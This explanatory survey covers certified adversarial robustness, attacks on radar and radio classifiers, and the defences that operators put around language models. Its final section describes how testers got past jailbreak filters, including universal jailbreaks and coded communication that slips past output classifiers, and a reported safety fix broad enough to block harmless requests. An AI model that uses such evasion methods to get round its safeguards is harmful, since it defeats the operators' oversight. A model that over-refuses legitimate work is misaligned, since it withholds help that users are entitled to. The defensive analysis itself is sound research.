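A developer could combine a patch-certified classifier with an L2-certified one and accept a label only when both agree. If an attacker stays within the limit of either certificate, at least one classifier keeps its original label, so the pair can't agree on a different one. But the attacker may still make them disagree, which leaves the system without an answer. The two certificates also don't cover a patch combined with a faint change elsewhere, because together they can exceed both limits.

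### Certificates and security

In a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Cullen and colleagues warned against treating certificates as proof of security. One of them, Montague, works at the Defence Science and Technology Group, Australia's defence research agency, and the other three are at the University of Melbourne.

They agree that certified defences have an important advantage because a certificate rules out a whole family of attacks at once, so the defender can stop reacting to each new method. Most other defences are best responses to particular attacks, and an attacker needs only one method that the defender didn't anticipate. This description is too harsh on multi-step adversarial training, but it fits most of the defences that adaptive attacks later broke.

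Their main objection is that a certificate establishes only that a label is stable, so the label may still be wrong and the input may already have been attacked. Suppose a picture of a ship has a certified radius of 0.4. An attacker alters it by an L2 distance of 2, well outside that radius, and 99 per cent of the altered picture's noisy copies are labelled "truck". With σ at 0.5, the program certifies "truck" with a radius of 1.16. The defender sees only the altered picture, whose larger radius makes its certificate look stronger than the original's.

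In an extreme case, a classifier could ignore its input and return "truck" for 75 per cent of all noisy copies. With σ at 0.5, it would certify every picture as "truck" within a radius of about 0.34, even pictures of ships. Researchers could detect this by measuring certified accuracy on a test set with known labels, but a system in use has no such labels to check against.

The objection is weaker if something limits how much the attacker can change the picture. If the largest possible change has an L2 norm of 1, and a picture is certified as a "truck" with a radius of 1.16, then the original picture lies within that radius and must have the same label. An attack can't have changed the label, although the label could still be an ordinary mistake. For most real systems, however, nobody knows a reliable limit in the L2 norm, and an attacker with a sticker has no reason to stay within one.

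Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An attacker who knows that a picture's radius is 1.16 can limit the search to larger changes. Hiding the radius helps against an attacker who can only submit pictures and read the results, but it won't make much difference against one with a copy of the model, who can calculate the radius independently.

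The paper warns more broadly of "security theater", protection that reassures users more than it protects them. Organisations may neglect other safeguards if they hear that a model has guaranteed robustness. The argument is plausible, but it relies largely on an analogy with research on privacy guarantees, and the paper presents no measurements of how users of certified models behave.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification, arguing that a model used where security is critical must at least resist input changes that are small in an ℓp norm, and that certificates end the cycle of attacks and defences within that limit. It also suggests that accuracy, robustness and the ability to prove robustness may not fundamentally conflict. The results from 2025 and 2026 don't settle this. The best certified models still lose accuracy, but current training methods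 could be the cause.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial guarantees can improve security. They disagree with the defenders of certification mainly about how people will use the guarantees. An engineer who understands the limits of a certificate can use it to rule out one family of attacks without testing, but still has to test the model against rotations, stickers and any other changes that a real attacker could make.

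## What happens when the learned system is itself a radar or radio receiver?

When the learned system is a radar or radio receiver, certified robustness and adversarial training can both defend the same signal against the same jammer. The size of a perturbation is also a physical quantity. Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise a signal's modulation (the way a transmitter encodes data in a radio wave), identify vehicles in radar images and distinguish between kinds of jamming. An attacker can mislead any of these networks with a carefully shaped transmission that may be much weaker than ordinary jamming.

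### A certificate measured in jamming energy

A modulation classifier usually works on a short window of I/Q samples. Each sample is a pair of numbers, the in-phase and quadrature values, which together record the wave's strength and phase at one moment. The energy received during the window is proportional to the sum of the squares of all these numbers, which is also the square of the L2 norm. If x is the signal and δ is what the jammer adds to it, then

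J/S = ‖δ‖² / ‖x‖².

If the receiver scales every signal to a norm of 1, a certified radius of 0.1 covers any perturbation with up to 0.1² = 0.01 of the signal's energy, which is 20 decibels below the signal. The certificate holds whether the jammer transmits steadily or at ten times the power for a tenth of the window, and on one frequency or many.

In the burn-through formula, the certificate guarantees an M of at least 0.01 against every jamming waveform, so it protects only against very weak jamming. Burn-through range varies with the square root of M, so in the Navy handbook's example the range would be 1.5 kilometres, compared with 15 kilometres for a radar that tolerates jamming as strong as the echo.

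Randomised smoothing also has to add far more noise than the jamming it guards against. Suppose a window has 128 samples, or 256 numbers, and a norm of 1. If 99 per cent of the noisy copies receive the same label, the certified radius is 2.33σ, so a radius of 0.1 requires a σ of about 0.043. The added noise has an average energy of 256 × 0.043², or 0.47, which is only 3 decibels below the signal. The classifier therefore has to recognise the modulation through noise with 47 times the energy of the strongest jamming that the certificate covers.

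### From received energy to a transmitter

The certificate's limit applies to the jamming energy at the classifier's input. To work out which jammers fall within it, an engineer also needs the antenna gains and distances. Suppose a 10-watt transmitter is 10 kilometres from the receiver, a jammer is 20 kilometres away, and all the gains are equal. In free space, both signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the jammer reaches the certified limit of −20 decibels with 10 × 0.01 × (20/10)² = 0.4 watts. If low sidelobes make the receiving antenna 20 decibels less sensitive in the jammer's direction, the jammer needs 100 times as much power, or 40 watts, to reach the same limit.

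Because buildings and terrain reflect radio waves, an engineer can state only how likely the jamming is to stay within the certified limit. Engineers often model a channel with many reflections and no clear direct path as Rayleigh fading. In that model, the jamming exceeds 4.6 times its average power 1 per cent of the time, and the wanted signal falls below a hundredth of its average power 1 per cent of the time. A jammer that is usually 40 decibels below the signal can therefore briefly reach the certified limit.

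Processing before the classifier also changes the ratio. The certificate's limit is the same for all waveforms, but after pulse compression, for example, a noise jammer needs far more power to exceed it than a DRFM jammer does.

The channel also makes the attacker's task harder. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated attacks on a modulation classifier. A perturbation works only if it reaches the classifier with the right strength and phase, and the channel between the attacker and the receiver alters both. Attacks that ignored the channel failed, and an attack designed for one receiver did not fool a second receiver elsewhere.

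Kim and colleagues assumed that the perturbation arrived in step with the signal. This is difficult to achieve if the attacker tailors the perturbation to each signal, because the attacker has to receive the signal, calculate the perturbation and transmit it. At a million samples a second, a window of 128 samples lasts 128 microseconds. If the path through the attacker is 15 kilometres longer than the direct path, the perturbation arrives 50 samples late, even if the calculation takes no time. Travel time also limits a stand-off jammer that follows a radar's frequency hops.

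A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the classifier on most signals, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate a new one for each signal. Kim and colleagues built one from 40 recorded signals and found that knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the exact signal. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) simulated poor timing, weak channels, intermittent transmission and limited knowledge of the classifier. Each made the attacks less effective, but low-power attacks still reduced accuracy significantly. A certificate's guarantee does not depend on the attacker facing any of these difficulties.

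### Smoothing a modulation classifier

Kim and colleagues also tried an early form of smoothing, with 20 noisy copies of each signal. In one example, the attacker altered a signal to make the classifier mistake its modulation for a similar type. Fourteen copies received the correct label and six the wrong one, which was too close for 95 per cent confidence, so the classifier abstained. In another, all 20 copies received the correct label. The team reported no certified radius, but 20 unanimous votes would certify a radius of only about 1.1σ at that confidence under Cohen and colleagues' formula.

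In *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) added a low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies. They used RML2016.10a, a dataset of 220,000 simulated signal windows covering 11 types of modulation. Most of the signals' energy lay at low frequencies, whereas perturbations from the one-step attack FGSM and the multi-step attack PGD spread over a wider band. The filter could therefore remove some of the perturbation without removing much of the signal.

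If the filter comes after the smoothing noise, it counts as part of the classifier and the usual radius applies. If it comes before the noise, the radius has to be divided by the filter's Lipschitz constant, which is the most it can amplify any frequency. A filter that amplifies no frequency therefore doesn't shrink the radius.

The defence raised accuracy by an average of 19.4 per cent under FGSM and 18.2 per cent under PGD. Some of this gain may depend on the attacks used, because an attacker who knew about the filter could put the whole perturbation into the band it passes. The filter also works poorly on some signals. With a very low cut-off, it weakened single-sideband signals, which occupy only one side of their carrier frequency, by 9.8 decibels, but weakened the perturbations added to them by only 3 decibels.

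The certified results are harder to interpret. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues report that filtered smoothing certified more signals than adversarially trained classifiers did. This is unsurprising, because adversarial training doesn't teach a model to classify signals in Gaussian noise. They also claim better accuracy than plain smoothing in their abstract, but write in their results that plain smoothing consistently outperformed the other models.

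The paper also describes 0.001 as both σ, normally the standard deviation, and the variance of the noise. With 10,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 0.003 if 0.001 is the standard deviation and about 0.1 if it is the variance. For a signal with a norm of 1, those radii correspond to jamming 50 and 20 decibels below the signal. The paper doesn't state how the signals were scaled, so knowing which meaning was intended would still not be enough to calculate a jammer's power.

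### Adversarial training on radio signals

Adversarial training on radio signals has to cover a wide range of perturbation strengths. Developers of image classifiers usually train for one limit, but the jamming a receiver picks up grows by 6 decibels each time the jammer halves its distance from the receiver. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler argue that ordinary adversarial training prepares a classifier for one attack setting and works poorly in others. They trained several classifiers, each for a different perturbation level, and used another network to estimate the level and select a classifier. This raised accuracy by 30 to 50 per cent compared with conventional adversarial training. An attacker might respond by misleading the network that selects the classifier.

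Two related studies found similar problems. *ROME* (2025) studies receivers that use neural networks to recover a message's meaning, and reports that a model hardened against high-power jamming typically does poorly against low-power jamming. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) studies classifiers that recognise individual transmitters by small quirks in their signals. Models trained with FGSM or PGD did worse than the paper's own method, especially against large perturbations. A model trained on one-step attacks sometimes became more accurate as FGSM perturbations grew, which suggests catastrophic overfitting like that seen in image classifiers.

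A test with 24 types of modulation seems to show that adversarial training fails against attacks not used in training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, trained a classifier against PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.16. Its accuracy fell to 30.2 per cent under DeepFool and 32.1 per cent under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest change that alters the label.

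However, the classifier was also weak against the attack it had trained on. The team's own defence kept 39.8 per cent accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.15, which they report as a relative improvement of at least 20.58 per cent over adversarial training. The adversarially trained model therefore reached at most 33 per cent under PGD, close to its accuracy under the two new attacks. The perturbations were also fairly strong. If the signals had an average power of 1 per sample, changing every value by 0.16 would add jamming only about 13 decibels below the signal. Adversarial training seems to have given weak protection in general, rather than good protection against PGD that failed to carry over to the new attacks.

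The team's alternative was a denoiser, a network trained on unattacked signals to remove noise before classification. It kept 60.1 per cent accuracy under DeepFool and 61.3 per cent under Carlini–Wagner, and took 1.2 hours of processor time to train instead of 14.7. It seems generic because its training used no attacks. But Liu, Wang and colleagues describe no adaptive attack that targets the denoiser and the classifier together. Accuracy with the denoiser was also higher under AutoAttack (46.7 per cent) than under PGD (42.3 per cent) at the same limit of 0.1, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger test. That would make sense if the attacks had targeted only the classifier.

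### Recognising targets in radar images

A synthetic aperture radar combines echoes received along its flight path into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. Researchers usually test classifiers for such images on MSTAR, a public US dataset of radar images of ten types of military vehicle.

The jamming's energy still partly limits how much these images can change. Forming the image is nearly linear, so the jamming adds its own image to the real one. If the classifier uses the strength of each pixel and ignores its phase, the change in a pixel can't exceed the strength of the jamming there, and an L2 limit still works. If the software compresses the brightness scale to make faint objects visible, the same jamming can change dark pixels far more than bright ones, so the size of the change no longer corresponds to the jamming's energy.

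Much of the work on adversarial training for radar images borrows its perturbation limits from work on photographs. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers against PGD with the usual L∞ limit of 8/255, then compressed them by up to 18.3 times for use on small satellites. They define robustness as accuracy under PGD, so their results cannot show whether the training also protected against other attacks, or whether any such protection survived compression.

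*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary smoothing with a vote among synthetic views. A generative model takes the radar image, which may have been attacked, and produces images of the same vehicle from other angles. The classifier labels each one, and the most common label becomes the final classification. The tests used PGD and attacks that imitate a few extra reflecting points on the vehicle. The table shows accuracy on 500 MSTAR images.

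| Attack | No defence | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.002 | Ten synthetic views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| PGD, limit 0.001 | 44.0% | 59.6% | 95.5% |
| PGD, limit 0.005 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.2% |
| Three added reflecting points | 30.5% | 27.6% | 85.6% |

The failure of Gaussian smoothing is consistent with its proof, which covers only changes within a certified radius. With σ at 0.002, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify an L2 radius of only about 0.008, whereas changing every pixel of a 64 by 64 image by 0.001 produces an L2 change of 0.064. Raising σ to 0.01 reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 28.9 per cent, which suggests that the classifier had not learned to cope with noise.

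Synthetic views did much better, but the Gaussian proof doesn't apply to them. Accuracy with them also hardly changed as PGD grew five times stronger, so an attack that includes the generative model would be a more informative test.

Other attacks fall outside the L2 threat model. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) bends parts of the radar image slightly instead of adding noise. Moving bright points by even one pixel can produce a large L2 change that is hard to notice, as rotating a photograph can. The attacker would still need a way to produce such a distortion in a real radar.

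### Recognising known and unknown jammers

A jamming recogniser lets a radar choose a countermeasure automatically, but training it on a fixed list of jammers recreates the main weakness of a threat library, which is that it cannot identify a threat it does not contain. The network scores each type on the list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a new jammer scores 6 for spot noise, 1 for swept noise and 0 for range-gate pull-off, the network gives spot noise a probability of 99 per cent, only because the other two types fit worse. A library search can end without a match, but this network always picks one of the types on its list.

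An attacker can exploit this without inventing a new jammer. A small perturbation could make the radar misclassify a pull-off signal as noise and respond by changing frequency, which would be useless.

Some recognisers look for traces of the jammer's hardware instead. According to *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, a DRFM that stores a signal's phase in coarse steps leaves artefacts in the copy's spectrum, which a radar can use to detect and classify the jamming. Such a detector could recognise many DRFM jammers it had never seen, but better hardware makes the traces harder to find. For a steady tone, the strongest artefact is about 17 decibels below the copy when the phase is stored with three bits (eight possible phases), and about 48 decibels below with eight bits.

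Open-set methods let a recogniser label a signal "unknown". They typically measure how far the network's internal representation of a signal lies from those of the training examples, and reject the signal if the distance exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more new jammers but also rejects more familiar ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 signals come from a new jammer, and the recogniser rejects 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It reports about 58 unknowns, of which only eight are new.

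In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) let a modulation classifier reject signals. Under universal perturbations designed with full knowledge of the system, it was significantly more accurate than an undefended network. However, the test used altered signals of known types, and spotting a new type of jammer is a different task.

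Even correctly labeling a jammer "unknown" doesn't identify a countermeasure. The radar can fall back on broad protections such as random hopping while analysts study the recording and then add the new jammer to the list. Open-set recognition therefore helps engineers notice sooner that they need a patch, but they still have to make it. A jammer that imitates a familiar type closely enough won't trigger the warning.

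### Physical limits on the attacker

Many published attacks would be difficult to carry out in the field. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, studied such attacks on military systems that search for a hidden target with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies.

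Keeping the model secret gave some protection, but it was not the main obstacle to an attack. In a small test on CIFAR-10, an attacker with full knowledge of a classifier reduced its accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18 per cent, too low for the classifier to be reliable.

Distance was a much bigger problem. The researchers attached printed adversarial patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Digital versions of the patches had reduced detection to almost zero, but the printed ones stopped working when the drone flew above about 100 feet. At realistic surveillance distances, a patch might have to be as large as a football field. Even an attack that worked on 99 per cent of video frames would let the system identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it.

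For imaging radar, the RAND team simulated corner reflectors, metal shapes that send a radar's signal straight back. A reflector one foot wide can appear as large on radar as an object of 500 square metres. Placing reflectors at the centre of each vehicle reduced a detector's average precision, a combined measure of finding and identifying vehicles, from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining with reflectors in the images, a threat-specific patch, reversed almost all of the loss, bringing average precision back to 56 per cent. The team did not test whether larger reflectors would defeat the patch.

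The team estimates that developing such a fix takes days to weeks, installing new software takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. How long it takes to notice the attack is hard to predict and depends partly on luck. Retraining quickly therefore helps little if nobody checks the system's mistakes.

An attacker who can transmit also has simpler options than adversarial noise. A DRFM can add false objects to a radar image or hide real ones, which fools human analysts as well as neural networks. It has to track the radar accurately, but according to the RAND study, using such a transmitter only for noise that misleads a network makes no operational sense. Simple methods were also more effective in the communications tests. A system that identified speakers by voice was correct 82 per cent of the time on average. An adversarial attack reduced this to 70 per cent, while adding ordinary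 static reduced it to 56 per cent and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent.

These results apply less directly to modulation classifiers and jamming recognisers. The RAND team did not study systems that analyse radar signals, or attacks that create false targets. A radio attacker also doesn't need a football-field-sized patch, because the receiver's antenna picks up whatever reaches it in the right band. The attacker still needs enough power, the right timing and knowledge of the channel to deliver a precise waveform. For an attacker who has plenty of power but lacks the timing or channel knowledge, ordinary jamming is easier, and a certificate that covers only perturbations at least 20 decibels below the signal offers no guarantee against it.

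## How do operators of language models combine broad filters and quick fixes?

Companies that run language models put broad filters around them to block jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model give answers that its developers trained it to refuse. When a jailbreak gets through, the companies update the filters. Neither practice relies on certified robustness, because the certificates used for images fit text poorly.

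### Why a certified radius fits text poorly

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can replace, add or delete a token but can't change it slightly, the way they could brighten a pixel. A certificate for text can therefore count edits, but the number of edits is a poor guide to whether a request is harmful.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post by the US company that makes the Claude models, gives recipes for mustard as an example of permitted content and recipes for mustard gas as an example of prohibited content. Requests for the two can differ by one word, so a filter that labels both correctly can't have a certified radius of one word around either. A prohibited request and its translation may have no words in common, yet the filter has to block both.

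Researchers who certify image classifiers limit changes to an image so that a ship still looks like a ship. For text, no limit on the number of edits ensures that the meaning stays the same. The operator also cares about the model's answer, which a certificate for the request doesn't cover.

### A filter trained from a written description

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built a filter from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the constitution lists obtaining restricted chemicals as content to block and explaining school chemistry as content to allow. A language model without safety training wrote example requests and answers for each category. The team used software to translate and paraphrase these examples and to disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks, then trained two classifiers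 on the results and ordinary harmless text.

The input classifier checks the request. The output classifier estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it is generated, but some harmful text may appear before the cut-off. This happened in 117 of 10,000 answers to jailbreaks in a test.

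The main target was the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues explain the choice with a simple model of a project whose steps must all succeed. They assume a 95 per cent chance of success at each step with detailed help, and 50 per cent with half the detail. If the filter lets through detailed help for 60 per cent of the steps and partial help for the rest, the average chance per step is

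0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

A ten-step project then succeeds about 7 per cent of the time instead of 60. The real benefit is probably smaller, because an attacker could notice a failed step and ask again.

To test a prototype, the team invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that obtained answers to ten prohibited questions. About 183 actively took part and together spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that the model gives without safeguards. However, the prototype would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so the result is weak evidence of how well a usable filter would work.

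An improved version of the filter was practical. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. But it wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26 per cent in a harder one, so a working chemist would notice it much more than most users would.

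In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its filter that covered chemical weapons. The filter held for the first five days, but in the last two days four participants obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader helped the attackers by showing at once whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also helped them by leaving the filter unchanged throughout, so the contest tested the broad filter without quick fixes.

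### Examining both sides of a conversation

Further testing exposed attacks that got past classifiers examining only the request or only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which examines the answer together with the request. This took more computation, so they then used a small classifier to screen all traffic and a larger one to check only what the small one flagged.

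The final version uses a linear probe for the first stage. The probe calculates a weighted sum of internal values that the language model already produces, so it needs almost no extra compute. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined the scores from both.

The table compares the four versions. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it obtained answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

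| Filter | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is clear, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds only about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few weaknesses. If the first and last versions were equally hard to break, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the last one about 15 per cent of the time. With the three newer versions pooled, testers found eight weaknesses in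 993,000 attempts, a result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. Even this comparison assumes that the testers were equally skilled and motivated, although the payments and questions changed between rounds.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The 0.38 per cent figure comes from the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, and its refusal rate was 0.073 per cent, so the drop from that baseline is only about a third.

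### Retraining after a new attack

Operators who use quick fixes assume that some attacks will get through. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a filter could adapt after its developers had seen just one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. They had a language model write variants of each example for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy, then retrained an input filter on the variants and on harmless queries.

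Across three language models, retraining reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 99.6 per cent for strategies the developers had seen, and 93.6 per cent for altered versions of them. An attack that had worked half the time would then work about once in 500 attempts, or once in 31 if the attacker altered it. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly.

Much of the improvement came from training on the variants. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12 per cent when the team retrained on the original examples alone, and about 1.3 per cent when it used all the variants. Another method, in which a language model wrote text patterns that matched the known jailbreaks, also worked well on familiar attacks but lost more of its effect on altered ones. A patch can therefore cover a whole family of attacks if its developers train it on enough examples, but a patch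 that matches the wording of one attack covers little else.

All the altered attacks were still variants of attacks the developers had seen. The study does not show that retraining would stop a seventh strategy, and it assumes that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues also warn that quick fixes are inadequate when one harmful answer could cause great damage, because the operator responds only after the first successful attack.

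### How fast operators patch, and whether fixes hold

There is little public evidence on how quickly operators can patch their filters. The papers on the two generations of Constitutional Classifiers came out nearly a year apart, but the second generation was a redesign, so the gap doesn't show how quickly Anthropic can retrain a filter already in use. Software updates can reach every user of a hosted model at once, whereas a radar threat library has to go out to individual units. Operators still have to test each update for new false refusals.

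In 2026, a hurried fix to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 affected harmless use. Researchers reported that the model could be induced to do software security work that its safeguards were supposed to prevent. The US government blocked foreign access, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the model came back after three weeks with a wider safety margin that also blocks some clearly harmless requests.

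The three weeks include a dispute with the government, so they are a poor measure of engineering time. Not everyone was convinced that the model needed fixing. In Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who had read the report behind the restriction, argues that no jailbreak had occurred and that the model had done standard defensive work. She warns that making models worse at such work harms defenders. The fix was quick, but it was also broad. An operator who doesn't know how an attack will change next can block a wider range of requests, but this makes the model less useful to honest users.

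Adaptive evaluations in 2025 and 2026 still found ways past deployed safeguards, including universal jailbreaks in every system covered by the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Jailbreaks have become harder to find in at least some models. AISI needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier, an increase from minutes to several hours according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). Several hours of work is a substantial obstacle for a casual user but a small one for an organised group. Because the comparison is between two different models, it also doesn't show whether the fix for any particular jailbreak held.

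Similar caution applies to Anthropic's own figures. No one in the paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### How generic is the broad filter?

The constitution limits the filter to certain subjects. Sharma and colleagues did not train their chemical-weapons classifiers to recognise plans for a bank robbery, for example. Within its subject, the filter is meant to work however an attacker phrases the request, and the 2025 tests provide some evidence that it does. They included 5,681 jailbreaks built with techniques the team kept out of the training examples, and the protected model refused more than 95 per cent of them. But the same team designed both the training set and the test, and outside attackers may think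 of techniques that neither contains.

The filter still depends heavily on its training examples. It became more robust as Sharma and colleagues added training data and more ways of disguising it. Including the examples written from the list of permitted content improved robustness by more than 40 per cent at the same rate of false refusals. Those examples contain no attacks, but they help the classifier separate harmless requests from harmful ones, so the developers can set a stricter threshold without blocking more ordinary users.

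Some of the filter's apparent breadth also comes from older patches. The developers trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the message contained, because coded answers can get past the output classifier. This rule was part of the filter from the start, but it targets a known form of evasion.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced their output classifier with an exchange classifier, which was their standard input classifier applied to both sides of the conversation with no special training. Testers then found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. The old filter's main problem may therefore have been missing information rather than missing examples, much as conical scanning was vulnerable because it compared echoes received at different times. However, the new classifier was also larger, which could explain part of the improvement.

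Evading a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues applied two successful evasion methods to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent correctly without them, 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. The difference between the two methods suggests that a determined attacker could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

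### Monitoring and bans

An attacker who can try again without penalty will eventually find most weaknesses. Monitoring makes failed attempts risky, as a home-on-jam missile makes jamming risky. Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigating them, and updating the filter if they have found a weakness. The operator could also close their accounts.

Suppose an ordinary user sends 1,000 messages a month and the filter wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, only about 2 users in 10,000 would get five or more flags in a month. An attacker who triggers the filter on half their attempts would get five flags after about ten attempts. Testers made 198,000 attempts before finding one serious weakness in the newest filter. If the operator closed accounts after five flags, an attacker flagged at the same rate would use up roughly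 20,000 accounts making that many attempts.

In practice, false flags are not independent, because a chemist may trigger the filter repeatedly through legitimate work. Somebody should therefore review an account before closing it. Attackers can also buy or steal accounts, and those who use somebody else's jailbreak may never trigger the filter. Identity checks would make replacement accounts harder to obtain. Techzine reports that Anthropic was preparing such checks, presumably to comply with the export restrictions.

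There seems to be no public data on how many attackers are stopped or deterred by account bans. Bans also depend on the operator controlling access to the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose learned parameters are public, can run it without an account and attack it as often as they like.
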